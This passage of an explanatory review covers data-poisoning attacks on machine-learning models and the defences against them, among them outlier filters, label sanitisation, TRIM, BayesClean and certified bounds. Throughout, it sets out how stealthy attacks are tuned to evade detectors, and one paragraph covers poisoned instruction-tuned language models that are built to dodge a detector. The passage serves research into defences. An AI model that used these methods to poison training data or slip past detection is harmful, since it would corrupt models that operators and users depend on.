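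An outlier filter may also miss poisoned points that look too typical. Beta Poisoning, the shortcut in *The Hammer and the Nut*, puts wrongly labelled points near the centre of the other class. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) found that these points crowd together, so they reversed the usual nearest-neighbour rule and flagged points whose neighbours were unusually close. With a tuned threshold and 20% poison, this detector found all the poisoned images and flagged no genuine ones on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

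The 2018 filter would have trouble using this clue because it compares each new point with trusted examples, not with other new points. It could still catch a Beta Poisoning point if it is far from genuine examples of its claimed class. But these points are blends of several images, and a blend can be closer to real images than those images are to each other. When two classes are similar, a blend of images from one could pass as a member of the other.

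### What the trusted data is worth

Paudice and colleagues justify the trusted set by saying that an operator has the resources to check a small fraction of the data. In their experiments, however, the trusted set was as large as the training set. Each contained 200 emails for Spambase and 800 images for MNIST.

In these experiments, the defender could have done at least as well by throwing away all the untrusted data and training only on the trusted data used to fit the detectors. On Spambase, that trusted data was 200 clean, labelled emails. Training on a different 200 clean emails gave an error of 0.112, so training on the trusted emails alone should give about the same error, whatever the attacker does to the new data. The filtered classifier had an error of 0.116 under the optimal attack and 0.149 under random flipping. On MNIST, training on the 800 trusted images alone should give an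 error of about 0.037, compared with about 0.07 after filtering.

The experiments still show how well the detectors separate poisoned points from genuine ones. But in practice the filter is useful only if there is much more new data than trusted data, or if the new data contains something the trusted data lacks. The first case looks promising because the sampled-neighbour filter needed only 20 comparison points per class, although it still used all the trusted scores to set the threshold.

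New kinds of data are harder to filter. Operators retrain spam classifiers partly to learn about new spam campaigns, and messages from a new campaign may look unlike any trusted spam. A strict outlier filter would remove the examples the operator most wants the classifier to learn from, while a loose one would leave more room for poison. The random splits in the 2018 experiments avoid this problem because the trusted and new examples come from the same collection.

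### Correcting labels instead of deleting examples

Deleting an example whose label was flipped also discards its genuine features. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed changing suspicious labels instead. For each training example, the method finds the k nearest other examples. If the most common label among them has a share of at least η, the method assigns that label to the example.

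Suppose an email labelled ham has ten nearest neighbours, seven of them spam. With η at 0.5 or 0.7, the method relabels the email as spam, and with η at 0.8 it keeps the ham label. The experiments mostly used η = 0.5. With two classes, at least half the neighbours always share the more common label, so at this setting every example takes its neighbours' majority label regardless of its own.

The method can find suspicious labels without trusted examples, since the neighbours come from the same possibly poisoned training set. But the experimenters chose k based on performance on a validation set that the attacker could not alter. This set had 100 examples, as many as the training set.

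The experiments tested the relabelling method on Spambase, MNIST 1s and 7s, and a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, using ten random splits of each. The attacker flipped one label at a time, each time choosing the flip that raised the validation loss most after retraining. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the linear classifier's error by 2.8 on the breast cancer data, 6.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on Spambase. After relabelling, the error was close to its level before the attack on the breast cancer data and Spambase, and only slightly above it on MNIST.

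These results look better than the outlier filter's on Spambase, but the attacks were different. Paudice and colleagues expected an aggressive attacker to flip the labels of examples far from the boundary between the classes, where genuine neighbours can easily outvote them. Random flips include more examples near the boundary. The paper left less aggressive attacks for future work.

Relabelling can also make mistakes near the boundary, where spam and ham overlap, because a correctly labelled spam message may have mostly ham neighbours and be relabelled as ham. These mistakes probably explain why relabelling made the classifier slightly worse in the experiments when there was no attack. Paudice and colleagues expected the mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm overall.

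That balance isn't guaranteed. If 70% of the genuine messages in some region are ham, a vote among many neighbours will label almost everything there as ham, so the mistakes will all be spam labelled as ham. The effect on the classifier may be small, because a classifier that minimises its errors would predict ham in that region anyway. A higher η protects more genuine labels but leaves more poisoned ones in place. On the breast cancer data, the defence became less effective as η rose. Larger values of k helped when there was a lot of poison, and smaller values were slightly better when there was little or none.

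### Relabelling in later tests

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, compared relabelling with a defence of their own. Their learner was an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, and they measured accuracy on clean test data. These are some of the results for the SVM with and without relabelling:

| Data and attack | Labels flipped | Accuracy without relabelling | Accuracy with relabelling |
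|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1s and 7s, no attack | 0% | 0.992 | 0.977 |
| MNIST, flips of influential examples | 10% | 0.920 | 0.977 |
| MNIST, flips of influential examples | 25% | 0.741 | 0.795 |
| MNIST, flips from an attack called alfa-tilt | 25% | 0.713 | 0.526 |
| IMDB film reviews, flips of influential examples | 40% | 0.858 | 0.706 |

Relabelling almost completely repaired the damage from one attack on MNIST at 10% flips. Under alfa-tilt, which also chooses labels to maximise the learner's error, relabelling made a damaged classifier worse, leaving it little better than guessing. This may be because flipped examples formed the local majority in some places, so the neighbours' vote spread the wrong label to genuine examples.

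How much relabelling reduced accuracy on clean data depended heavily on the SVM's settings. On Moon, an artificial dataset with two features, relabelling lowered clean accuracy from 0.968 to 0.881 at one setting and did not change it at another. Relabelling did well on Moon against the attack it was designed to resist, the one-flip-at-a-time method from 2018, raising accuracy from 0.822 to 0.906 when 25% of labels were flipped.

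Bal and colleagues used different settings from the original experiments in these tests. They matched η to the amount of poison, from 0.95 at 5% down to 0.75, whereas the 2018 experiments mostly used 0.5. Bal and colleagues also used 1,000 neighbours for the film reviews. The failures may therefore be partly due to these settings, but a real operator would have to choose settings without knowing how many labels the attacker had flipped.

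A nearest-neighbour check also depends on the features it uses to measure distance. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied a backdoor attack that changes only labels, flipping 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10. Their check used no trusted data. It scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label, then deleted the most suspicious images instead of relabelling them.

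For the attack that aimed to make the model classify dogs with a hidden trigger as cats, distances were first measured using the internal features of a model trained on the poisoned labels. A randomly chosen image with a flipped label then had only a 54.6% chance of looking more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, barely better than guessing. The chance rose to 96.7% when distances were measured using a public image model that had never seen the labels. Training the first model on the flipped labels had moved the mislabelled images towards their false classes, so comparing them with their neighbours no longer revealed the wrong labels.

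Better features did not remove the problem of overlapping classes. Dey and Islam counted the images of one class that could be given another class's label and still have at least half their neighbours share it. No truck could pass as a deer, but 265 dogs could pass as cats. Deleting 5–6% of the training images cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 8.6% for trucks and deer, but only from 94.7% to 53.6% for dogs and cats. A different check, which compared each image with the average of each class, almost eliminated the truck backdoor but left the dog backdoor working about a quarter of the time. It had similar partial success on two other overlapping pairs. Trucks and deer were the only pair without overlap that they attacked, so the link between overlap and a surviving backdoor is plausible but rests on few cases.

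The same experiments show why detection scores can mislead. For dogs and cats, an established method for finding label errors ranked a random flipped image above a random clean one 95.9% of the time, and the class-average check did so 95.1% of the time. Yet after each method had removed 2,728 images, the backdoor worked on 67.3% of attempts with the established method and 25.7% with the class-average check. The ranking score covers the whole dataset, but only the top-ranked images are deleted, and the class-average check put far more flipped images among those.

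## Attacks that give up damage to avoid detection

An attacker who expects a filter has a reason to do less damage to avoid detection, unlike the attackers in the 2018 tests by Paudice and colleagues. Researchers model this attacker by changing the objective from damage alone to damage minus a penalty for looking suspicious. The weight on the penalty controls how much damage the attacker gives up.

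### Adding a penalty for unusual points

In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues wrote the new objective as

maximise W − φΛ,

where W is the damage, Λ measures how easily an outlier detector could pick out the poisoned point, and φ is the weight. When φ is zero, this is the ordinary attack on the learner.

With the averaging learner, a larger weight φ makes the attacker place the poisoned values closer to the honest data. Five poisoned values at x among the 100 honest ones shift the mean by x/21. Let the penalty be x², which grows quickly as the values move away from the honest data. The attacker then maximises x/21 − φx² by choosing x = 1/(42φ). As before, the filter removes every value further than 3 from zero.

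| Weight φ | Attacker's choice of x | Shift in the mean, no filter | Shift in the mean, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23.8 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 4.8 | 0.227 | 0 |
| 0.008 | 2.98 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Without a filter, a heavier penalty always means less damage. With the filter, the attack does no damage until the weight is large enough to bring the values inside the cut-off, and raising the weight further only reduces the damage. The best weight is 1/126, or about 0.0079, which puts the values at exactly 3. The attacker needs to know the cut-off to work this out.

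### A limit on the distance from genuine data

Frederickson and colleagues applied the idea to the LASSO attack by Xiao and colleagues, whose poisoned points tended to end up on the edge of an arbitrary box. They made the penalty zero while the poisoned point stayed within a chosen distance of its nearest genuine neighbour, and infinite beyond that. The search runs as before but stops when the point reaches the limit. The distance limit serves the same purpose as φ, and the edge of the feasible set now depends on where the genuine data lie.

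They also considered a smoother penalty based on the distance to the third-nearest neighbour. Its gradient jumps whenever a different genuine point becomes the third-nearest, and the search got stuck at a local maximum in a two-feature example, so they left the penalty out of the experiments.

The first two experiments tested whether outlier detectors could spot the poisoned points. They used a set of credit applications, the 1984 voting records of members of the US House of Representatives, and Spambase, with every feature rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. For each dataset, the researchers mixed two poisoned points with 40 genuine ones and scored all 42 with four detectors. These were a nearest-neighbour distance, a one-class SVM, the local outlier factor and an isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly and scores a point as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to separate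 it from the rest.

Three detectors (nearest-neighbour distance, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest) gave the original attack's poisoned points the highest outlier scores on all three datasets. With a distance limit of 1, the poisoned points rarely had the highest scores and usually scored much lower. The penalty used only the nearest-neighbour distance, so it also helped the attack evade the one-class SVM and the isolation forest, which the attacker had not optimised against.

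To measure how much damage an attacker gives up to avoid detection, Frederickson and colleagues trained a LASSO classifier on 50 genuine points with two features and one poisoned point. They repeated this 50 times for each distance limit from 0 to 10. Without a filter, the single poisoned point cut average accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With filters that removed points more than 1, 3 or 5 units from their nearest neighbour, accuracy fell only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9%.

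As long as the attacker's distance limit is below the filter's, the poisoned point passes, and raising the attacker's limit lets the point do more damage. Once the attacker's limit exceeds the filter's, the search moves the point past the filter's cut-off, the filter removes it, and the damage drops to zero. The drop is this sharp because the attacker and defender measured distance in the same way. Against a different detector, the attacker would have to guess which limit is safe.

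Frederickson and colleagues concluded that a strict filter was best for the defender in this test, but the three accuracies are so close that they barely support this. A strict filter also discards unfamiliar genuine messages when genuine data changes, as with new spam campaigns. If the operator adds only accepted messages to the reference data, later messages of the same kind will look just as unusual, and the model will never be trained on them.

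The accuracy results come only from the artificial data. On the three real datasets, outlier scores generally rose with the attacker's distance limit, but the experiments did not measure how much damage the stealthier points did.

### Generating poisoned points in bulk

Optimising points through repeated training is slow for large neural networks. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, instead trained a network to produce as many poisoned points as the attacker wants. Their method, pGAN, extends the generative adversarial network, in which one network generates fake examples while another learns to tell them from real ones. It has three parts:

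- The generator turns random noise into poisoned points that carry a label the attacker has picked.
- The discriminator estimates the probability d that a point with this label is genuine.
- The classifier stands in for the victim's model. It trains on a mixture of genuine and generated points, with a fraction λ generated.

Writing x for genuine points, g for generated ones and ℓ for the classifier's loss, the objective combines two quantities:

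S = average of log d(x) + average of log(1 − d(g))

C = −[λ × average ℓ(g) + (1 − λ) × average ℓ(x)]

S is high when the discriminator separates real points from fake ones, and C is high when the classifier fits its training data well. Training adjusts the discriminator and the classifier to maximise αS + (1 − α)C, and adjusts the generator to minimise it. The generator therefore learns to produce points that look genuine but that the classifier fits badly. An α near 1 favours stealth. At 1, pGAN is an ordinary generative network that imitates genuine data, and at 0 it has no penalty for being detected.

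The damage term measures the classifier's loss on the poisoned points, whereas the optimal attacks measure the loss on clean validation data after training. This shortcut means the attacker never has to calculate how moving a point would change the outcome of training. However, a point that the classifier fits badly often distorts the boundary between classes, but not always.

The main experiments used neural networks to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s, and sneakers from ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The classifier trained on 500 images per class, after a filter of the kind Paudice and colleagues proposed had removed outliers. With α at 0.1, the attack raised the error on digits from 2.5% to more than 12% when 40% of the training images were poisoned. Attacks with higher values of α did less damage, and the clothing classifier was harder to poison at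 every setting.

The attack used a lot of poisoned data to increase the error fivefold. The fake images were all labelled 5 and replaced genuine 5s, so 40% of the training set was 80% of the images labelled 5. The effect also shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images with the poisoned share held at 20%.

A more targeted version of the attack needed less poisoned data. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained the generator only on 3s and 5s to make a ten-digit classifier mistake 3s for 5s. With 4% of the training data poisoned, the classifier misread 13.1% of 3s as 5s, up from 1.1%, while its overall error rose only slightly. Only about one digit in ten is a 5, so 4% of the dataset is a large share of the images with that label.

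The outlier filter helped little. At settings meant to discard 5% or 10% of genuine images, it discarded a smaller share of the poisoned ones whenever α was at least 0.1, which slightly increased the poisoned fraction of the remaining data. According to the researchers, this happens because the generator concentrates on typical images and rarely produces the odd handwriting found in real data.

"Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets" also compares pGAN with a cautious form of label flipping, which flips the labels of only the examples closest to the average of the other class. pGAN did more damage and caused errors in one direction, while label flipping caused errors in both. The paper doesn't test an optimal attack, which would have taken too much computation for networks of this size, so the experiments do not show how much less damage pGAN does than an optimal attack would.

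### A risk function for regression

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, published in January 2026, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues returned to attacks that retrain the model as they search. Their attacker knows the training data, the features and the model, but not the defence. The attacker therefore designs one attack and hopes that it passes whatever defence is in place. The objective is

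maximise αL − (1 − α)R,

where L is the trained model's loss on clean validation data and R is the risk of detection. A high α now means an aggressive attack, the reverse of pGAN.

Many defences for regression remove points that lie far from the fitted line, so an obvious choice for the detection risk R is the poisoned points' squared distance from the line fitted to clean data. R is lowest for points on that line, but those points do no harm, because adding them does not change an ordinary least-squares fit.

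Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead used two copies of the clean line, one shifted up and one shifted down by σ, the typical distance of clean points from the line. R is the poisoned points' loss relative to the upper line multiplied by their loss relative to the lower one. For a single point at a vertical distance r from the clean line, each loss is half a squared distance, so

R = ½(r − σ)² × ½(r + σ)² = ¼(r² − σ²)².

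| Distance from the clean line | Risk, relative to a point on the line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| σ | 0 |
| 2σ | 9 |
| 3σ | 64 |
| 6σ | 1,225 |

The lowest risk is now at a distance of σ, where a point is no further out than ordinary noise but can still shift the line. As α rises from 0 to 1, the best position moves outwards from σ.

This works only if the two terms have similar sizes. Far from the line, R grows with the fourth power of the distance, so it can be much larger than the damage term even when its weight is small. In an artificial example that didn't correct for this difference, the poisoned point was a clear outlier at α = 1 and sat among the genuine data at α = 0.6, with no intermediate positions.

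The researchers therefore divided each term by a reference value. They divided the risk by the highest value that any batch of poisoned points reached when α was 1, and the damage by the validation loss just before the attacker optimised each batch. The transition then became gradual. Because the damage reference is a rule of thumb, not the true maximum, a given α may not mean the same degree of caution on two datasets.

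pGAN has a similar problem. When λ is small, the classifier's influence on the generator is much weaker than the discriminator's, and the generator learns to look genuine without doing much harm. Muñoz-González and colleagues dealt with this by training the generator with a larger λ than the share of poison they expected to use.

### When a defence does more harm than good

TRIM is one of the best-known defences for regression. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed it to work without trusted data, but the operator has to supply the number of poisoned points. If there are n genuine points, TRIM does the following:

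1. Fit a model to n points chosen at random.
2. Measure the model's error on every point and keep the n points with the smallest errors.
3. Fit a new model to those points, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops changing.

In the original tests, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's with up to 20% of the combined set poisoned, but those attacks were designed only to maximise damage, not to avoid detection.

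TRIM can fail badly when the poison sits among the genuine data. Suppose the genuine values are −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker adds three poisoned values at 2, which moves the average from 0 to 0.6. TRIM starts from 0.6 and, in each round, keeps the seven values closest to the current average and recalculates it. The first round removes −3, −2 and 3, which moves the average to 1.14. The next removes −3, −2 and −1, which moves it to 1.71, where it stays. Even with the exact number of poisoned values given to it, TRIM removes three genuine values and keeps all the poison.

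Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measure this with the defence gain, the percentage by which a defence lowers the model's error on clean test data. In the example, using TRIM raises the mean squared error on the honest values from 4.36 to 6.94, a defence gain of −59%. A negative gain means the operator would have been better off with no defence.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran the stealthy attack on four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use. They poisoned up to 45% of the training set, more than most earlier studies allowed. Jagielski and colleagues had stopped at 20%, arguing that attackers can usually control only a small part of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues counter that an attacker who finds a flaw in one sensor can often compromise many identical sensors with little extra effort, and might prefer many slightly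 wrong readings to a few extreme ones.

The tests covered two defences besides TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER. Huber regression penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, which limits the influence of outliers. SEVER computes the gradient of the loss at each training point and removes points with unusual gradients.

Without a defence, the error grew with α, so stealth did cost the attacker damage. With defences in place, the results were as follows:

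- At α = 1, where the attacker ignored detection, some defences helped only when the poisoned share was low, for example below 15%, and did harm above that.
- At α = 0.1, the stealthiest setting, most defences had a negative gain.
- Huber regression did poorly at every setting on all the datasets except appliances.
- On the loan data, the defences generally did worse for small neural networks than for linear regression.

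The defences may have failed partly because of how the experimenters set them up. For defences that reject a preset number of points, such as TRIM and SEVER, the experimenters set that number to 40% of the data. If 10% of the data is poisoned, such a defence must discard at least a third of the genuine points. If 45% is poisoned, it cannot remove all the poison even with perfect detection. A real operator wouldn't know the right number either, but a fixed 40% is a hard test when there is little poison.

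TRIM's settings don't fully explain why it misses poisoned points. In a separate artificial example, the researchers gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, and it still began to miss some when about 24% of the data was poisoned. They suspect that by then the poison had shifted the fitted line so much that genuine points had errors as large as the poisoned ones.

Some defenses also increased error in earlier work. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked ridge regression, Huber regression raised the error to 3.28 times that of the undefended model, and the effect-based filter that Nelson and colleagues had tried on spam raised it by 18%.

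*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found the same problem in world models, which predict what will happen after an action so that a robot or other agent can plan. The attacker altered up to 10% of the records used to update the model. The penalty was lowest when an altered record differed from the true one by about as much as the model's normal prediction error, much like the σ in the regression attack. On a simulated walking task, a defence modelled on TRIM made the agent perform worse than it did under the attack alone. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poison caused the defence to discard clean records.

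They also measured how the weight on stealth affected detection in a simulated pushing task, using the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned case above a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was 0.864 with a low weight and 0.509 with a high weight, which is hardly better than guessing. But the added stealth greatly reduced the damage. At the high weight, the attack lowered the agent's score from 1,784 to 1,641, while random changes of similar size lowered it to 1,476. None of the detectors had been adapted to the attack.

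### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also proposed a defence, BayesClean, that needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of how much poison there is. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a value for every training point and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The variance of each prediction has two parts, one for noise in the data and one for uncertainty about the model's weights.

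BayesClean learns the noise level from the training data, and poisoned points that don't fit the genuine pattern raise it. This increases the standard deviation and widens the band around the predictions, even though more data normally makes a model more certain. In a heavily poisoned dataset, genuine points can have large errors, and the wider band makes BayesClean less likely to throw them out.

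BayesClean accepts points close to their predicted value, flags those at a medium distance for inspection and rejects those further away. Two constants, c₁ and c₂, set the boundaries in standard deviations. In the main experiments, the researchers set these to 0.5 and 1.5 and rejected the flagged points too, so they removed every point more than half a standard deviation from its predicted value.

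BayesClean did about as well as the other defences when the poisoned share was low and the attack aggressive. It did better than most of them once poison exceeded roughly 20–30% of the data, including against stealthy attacks, and its gain was steadier as the share of poison grew. DUTI, which uses a small trusted dataset to find harmful training points, came closest to BayesClean and did well except on the Boston data. BayesClean was also competitive for neural networks, although some gains there were negative.

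The chosen constants look strict. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution, only about 38% of genuine points lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction, so a symmetric band of that width would discard about 62% of a clean dataset. A linear model with few features can tolerate that loss, but a model that depends on rare examples might not. With BayesClean, the operator doesn't have to guess the amount of poison but still has to choose how much data to discard.

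The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about BayesClean. Such an attacker might add a few extreme points to widen the band and let other poisoned points through. BayesClean would probably reject the extreme points, but it calculates the band before it rejects any points.

### Does the penalty measure real risk?

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that detection risk has no generally agreed definition. They chose a smooth penalty partly because it is easier to optimise than a filter's actual rule, which other attackers build into the search as a hard constraint. But a real filter either removes a suspicious point or keeps it, whereas the penalty only subtracts a little from the damage counted for that point.

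An attacker who is unsure about the filter would more naturally maximise the damage multiplied by the chance that the poison gets through. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) uses this idea in a game where the attacker chooses how far from the centre of the data to place the poison, and the defender chooses the filter's cut-off distance. Poison does damage only if it passes the filter, and the defender is also penalised for the genuine data that the filter removes.

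In the averaging example, suppose the filter's cut-off is equally likely to be 2 or 4. Five values at 2 always pass and shift the mean by 0.095. Five values at 4 shift it by 0.190 but pass only half the time, so their expected shift is also 0.095. A smooth penalty of x², with the weight that was ideal for a cut-off of 3, puts the values at 3. There they pass no more often than values at 4 and shift the mean less when they do, so their expected shift is only 0.071, which is worse for the attacker than placing them at either 2 or 4.

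The example also shows why a defender might want to be unpredictable. A filter with a fixed cut-off of 3 would allow a shift of 0.143. Ou and Samavi argue that neither side can usually settle on one choice. If the cut-off is fixed, the attacker moves just inside it, which gives the defender a reason to tighten it slightly, and this repeats until the filter loses too much genuine data. They recommend choosing the cut-off at random, with probabilities that make every cut-off in use equally attractive to the attacker.

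The attacker's risk also depends on how the operator responds to detection. If the operator only deletes suspicious points, the attacker loses those points and keeps the rest. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues motivate their attack with a worse outcome for the attacker, in which the operator discovers the poisoning and discards the whole training set. In that case, the risk should increase with the number of poisoned points. If each point independently has a 1% chance of exposing the attack, an attack with 40 points goes undetected 67% of the time, but one with 250 points does so only 8% of the time. Their risk function averages over a batch and does not grow with the number of points, so it favours the strategy they recommend, which is to spread the damage over many subtle points. Averaging may be reasonable when detectors raise many false alarms, because the operator would probably not react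 to a few more. It is less reasonable when one confirmed fake sensor reading would start an investigation.

The formula also gives odd results for groups of points. If a whole batch lies σ above the clean line, its risk is zero. If half the batch lies σ above and half σ below, the formula as written gives it four times the risk of a batch exactly on the line. A defence such as TRIM, which uses the size of each point's error, would treat the two shifted batches the same if errors were measured from the clean line. The penalty is better understood as a way of generating attacks with different degrees of caution than as an estimate of the chance of being caught.

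A penalty can still be useful if attacks designed with it evade real detectors. In the results above, such attacks often evaded standard detectors, even when the attacker had optimised against something else. Evasion may be harder when the defender examines the trained model as well as the data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a method for finding poisoning in language models trained to follow instructions. Two variants of an attack designed to avoid the detector produced twelve poisoned models. In all twelve, the attack became less successful and harder to detect, with the median success rate falling by 0.556 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only two models still had a success rate of at least 0.60, and the detector caught both. The attackers had designed their methods before the detector's final rule was fixed, so an attacker who knew the rule might have kept more of the attack's success.

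## Worst-case error bounds for a filter and learner together

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot show whether a cleverer attacker could do more damage. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack in a stated class could do. In their setting, the operator removes outliers and then trains a classifier on the remaining data.

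The attacker in this analysis knows the clean data, the filter and the learner. They can add points with any features and labels, up to a fraction ε of the size of the clean set, but can't change or delete existing examples. The error bound applies to the average loss on test data, so it is of little use for judging a targeted attack that sends one company's bid to the spam folder.

### Two filters built around class centres

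Both filters start from the centre of each class, which is the average of its genuine examples. Write μ for the centre of the class a point claims to belong to, and μ′ for the centre of the other class. The filters keep a point x if

sphere: ‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

slab: |(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)| ≤ s

The sphere filter limits the distance from the centre in every direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two centres. (The formula also multiplies this distance by the gap between the centres, so s has to allow for that.)

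The two clouds in the earlier SVM example are centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0). Suppose the sphere has a radius of 3.5 and the slab allows 2 units either way along the line through the centres. A point at (−1.5, 0) labelled +1 is 3 units from the +1 centre, so it passes the sphere filter, but the slab filter removes it. A point at (1.5, 5) with the same label passes the slab filter but fails the sphere filter. Steinhardt and colleagues used both filters, so the feasible set contains only points that pass both.

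The analysis first assumes that the operator knows the true centres. This is unrealistic, but it keeps the filter fixed. It also favours the defender, so a successful attack on this filter suggests that more realistic filters are vulnerable too.

### From test loss to a limit the defender can compute

As before, D is the clean training set, now with n points, P is the poison, F is the feasible set and w is the model's parameters. Let T(S, w) be the total loss of model w on a set of points S, and ℓ(w; x, y) its loss on a single point. The derivation has four steps:

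1. Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data, T(D, w)/n. The two should be close if the dataset is large and the model does not overfit.
2. Add the loss on the poison that passes the filter. Losses are never negative, so T(D, w)/n is at most T(D ∪ P, w)/n, with P now inside F.
3. Assume that the filter keeps all the clean data. The learner then trains on exactly D ∪ P, and its model is the one that minimises T(D ∪ P, w). The worst case over all attacks is M = max over P of min over w of T(D ∪ P, w)/n.
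4. Swap the maximum and the minimum. In M, the learner chooses w after seeing the poison. After the swap, the attacker chooses the poison after seeing w. Choosing second is never a disadvantage, so the swapped value is at least M.

The swap makes the problem much easier. For a fixed model, the worst poison is just the feasible point with the highest loss, repeated εn times. This gives

M ≤ min over w of U(w), where U(w) = T(D, w)/n + ε × (highest ℓ(w; x, y) in F).

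The attacker's search no longer has the learner's nested inside it. U(w) is also an upper bound on M for every w, so a defender who stops the search early still has a valid, though looser, bound. Setting w to the model trained on clean data gives a bound much like the general one that Suya and colleagues later proved for linear models.

The averaging learner shows how this works. Suppose the 100 honest values have mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is the squared distance from w, and the filter keeps values from −3 to 3. With five poisoned values,

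U(w) = 1 + w² + 0.05 × (3 + |w|)².

This is smallest at w = 0, where it equals 1.45. So no set of five poisoned values that passes the filter can raise the average squared distance to the honest values above 1.45. The worst attack puts all five at 3 and raises that average from 1 to only 1.02, so the limit is correct but loose.

### Finding a limit and an attack together

The algorithm that minimises U(w) also produces an attack. It starts with a simple model and repeats these steps εn times:

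1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to a list.
2. Calculate U(w) and remember the lowest value so far.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on the clean data and on the new point.

The lowest U(w) is the upper limit on M. The list is a candidate attack with exactly as many points as the attacker may add. Training on the clean data plus this attack gives a combined loss that an attacker can achieve, so M lies between that loss and the upper limit.

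Steinhardt and colleagues proved that for convex losses, the gap between the two is at most the algorithm's average regret. Regret is the extra loss from using the changing sequence of models instead of the best single model chosen in hindsight. For suitable algorithms, the average regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds increase. With enough poisoned points, the candidate attack is therefore nearly the worst possible for the combined loss.

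An attack can be nearly the worst for the combined loss and still do little damage. In the averaging example, the algorithm alternates between 3 and −3, because each new point pulls the average towards itself and gives the opposite end the highest loss. Three values at 3 and two at −3 give a combined loss of 1.449, almost exactly the upper limit. But the poisoned values nearly cancel out, so the loss on the honest values barely rises above 1.

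This happens because an average cannot fit values at both ends. Step 2 of the derivation is tight only when the trained model fits the poison well, so that most of the combined loss comes from clean data. In the image experiments, the model fitted the poison almost perfectly except when there was very little of it, so the candidate attack was close to the worst possible for the clean data as well.

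### Where the limit can fail

Steps 2 and 4 can make the limit too high, but never too low. The other two steps are approximations, and if either is badly wrong, an attacker could do more damage than the limit.

Step 1 fails when the model overfits, because the test loss can then be much higher than the loss on the clean training data. Limiting the size of the weights keeps the two losses close, and the limit can be looser when there is more data.

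Step 3 fails when the filter removes clean examples that the learner needs, such as messages from a new spam campaign, because the bound does not count the resulting mistakes. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest thresholds that remove, for example, 30% of the data, which is harmless only if the model learns the same things from the remaining 70%.

The upper limit also requires the learner to reach the minimum of its training loss. For neural networks, an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum, so the limit no longer holds, although the algorithm may still find useful attacks.

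Calculating the limit requires the clean data, which an operator under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present the limit as a way to compare defences at the design stage, using datasets known to be clean.

### Digits and dogs resist, film reviews do not

The first tests trained a linear SVM on two image datasets. MNIST 1s and 7s had 13,007 training images, and Dogfish had 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each converted into 2,048 features by a pretrained network. When the filter used the true class centres and the poison equalled 30% of the clean set (23% of the combined set), no tested attack raised the test error above 4% on either dataset.

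The certified upper bounds on error were 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish. These follow from bounds on the SVM's average loss. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.07 means that at most 7% of examples are misclassified.

The candidate attack did more damage than gradient ascent and label flipping, which also had to pass the filter. Gradient ascent seemed to get stuck in local maxima, and label flipping was too weak. Paudice and colleagues found that label flipping did more damage than their optimal attack on filtered spam data, but their optimal attack did not account for the filter. On MNIST, most of the candidate attack's points were close together at the edge of the feasible set.

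The same filter did much worse on IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative. Adding 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 (3%) raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Each feature records whether a word is present, so the attacker has to use whole numbers, and the problem was too large to solve exactly. Steinhardt and colleagues rounded an approximate solution, which left a large gap between their attack and the upper limit, so a stronger attack may be possible.

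They attribute the difference to two properties of the reviews. The centres of the positive and negative classes are close together compared with the spread of the data, and many of the 89,527 word features are irrelevant to the classification. Irrelevant features weaken a sphere filter because genuine examples vary a little in all of them. If the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, a typical example is about 10 units from its centre with 100 features and about 100 units away with 10,000. The filter has to allow that distance, and an attacker can use all of it in the direction that harms the classifier most. The slab filter restricts only an example's position along the line between the centres. A single word can't move a review very far, but an attacker can combine many words that push the classifier the same way.

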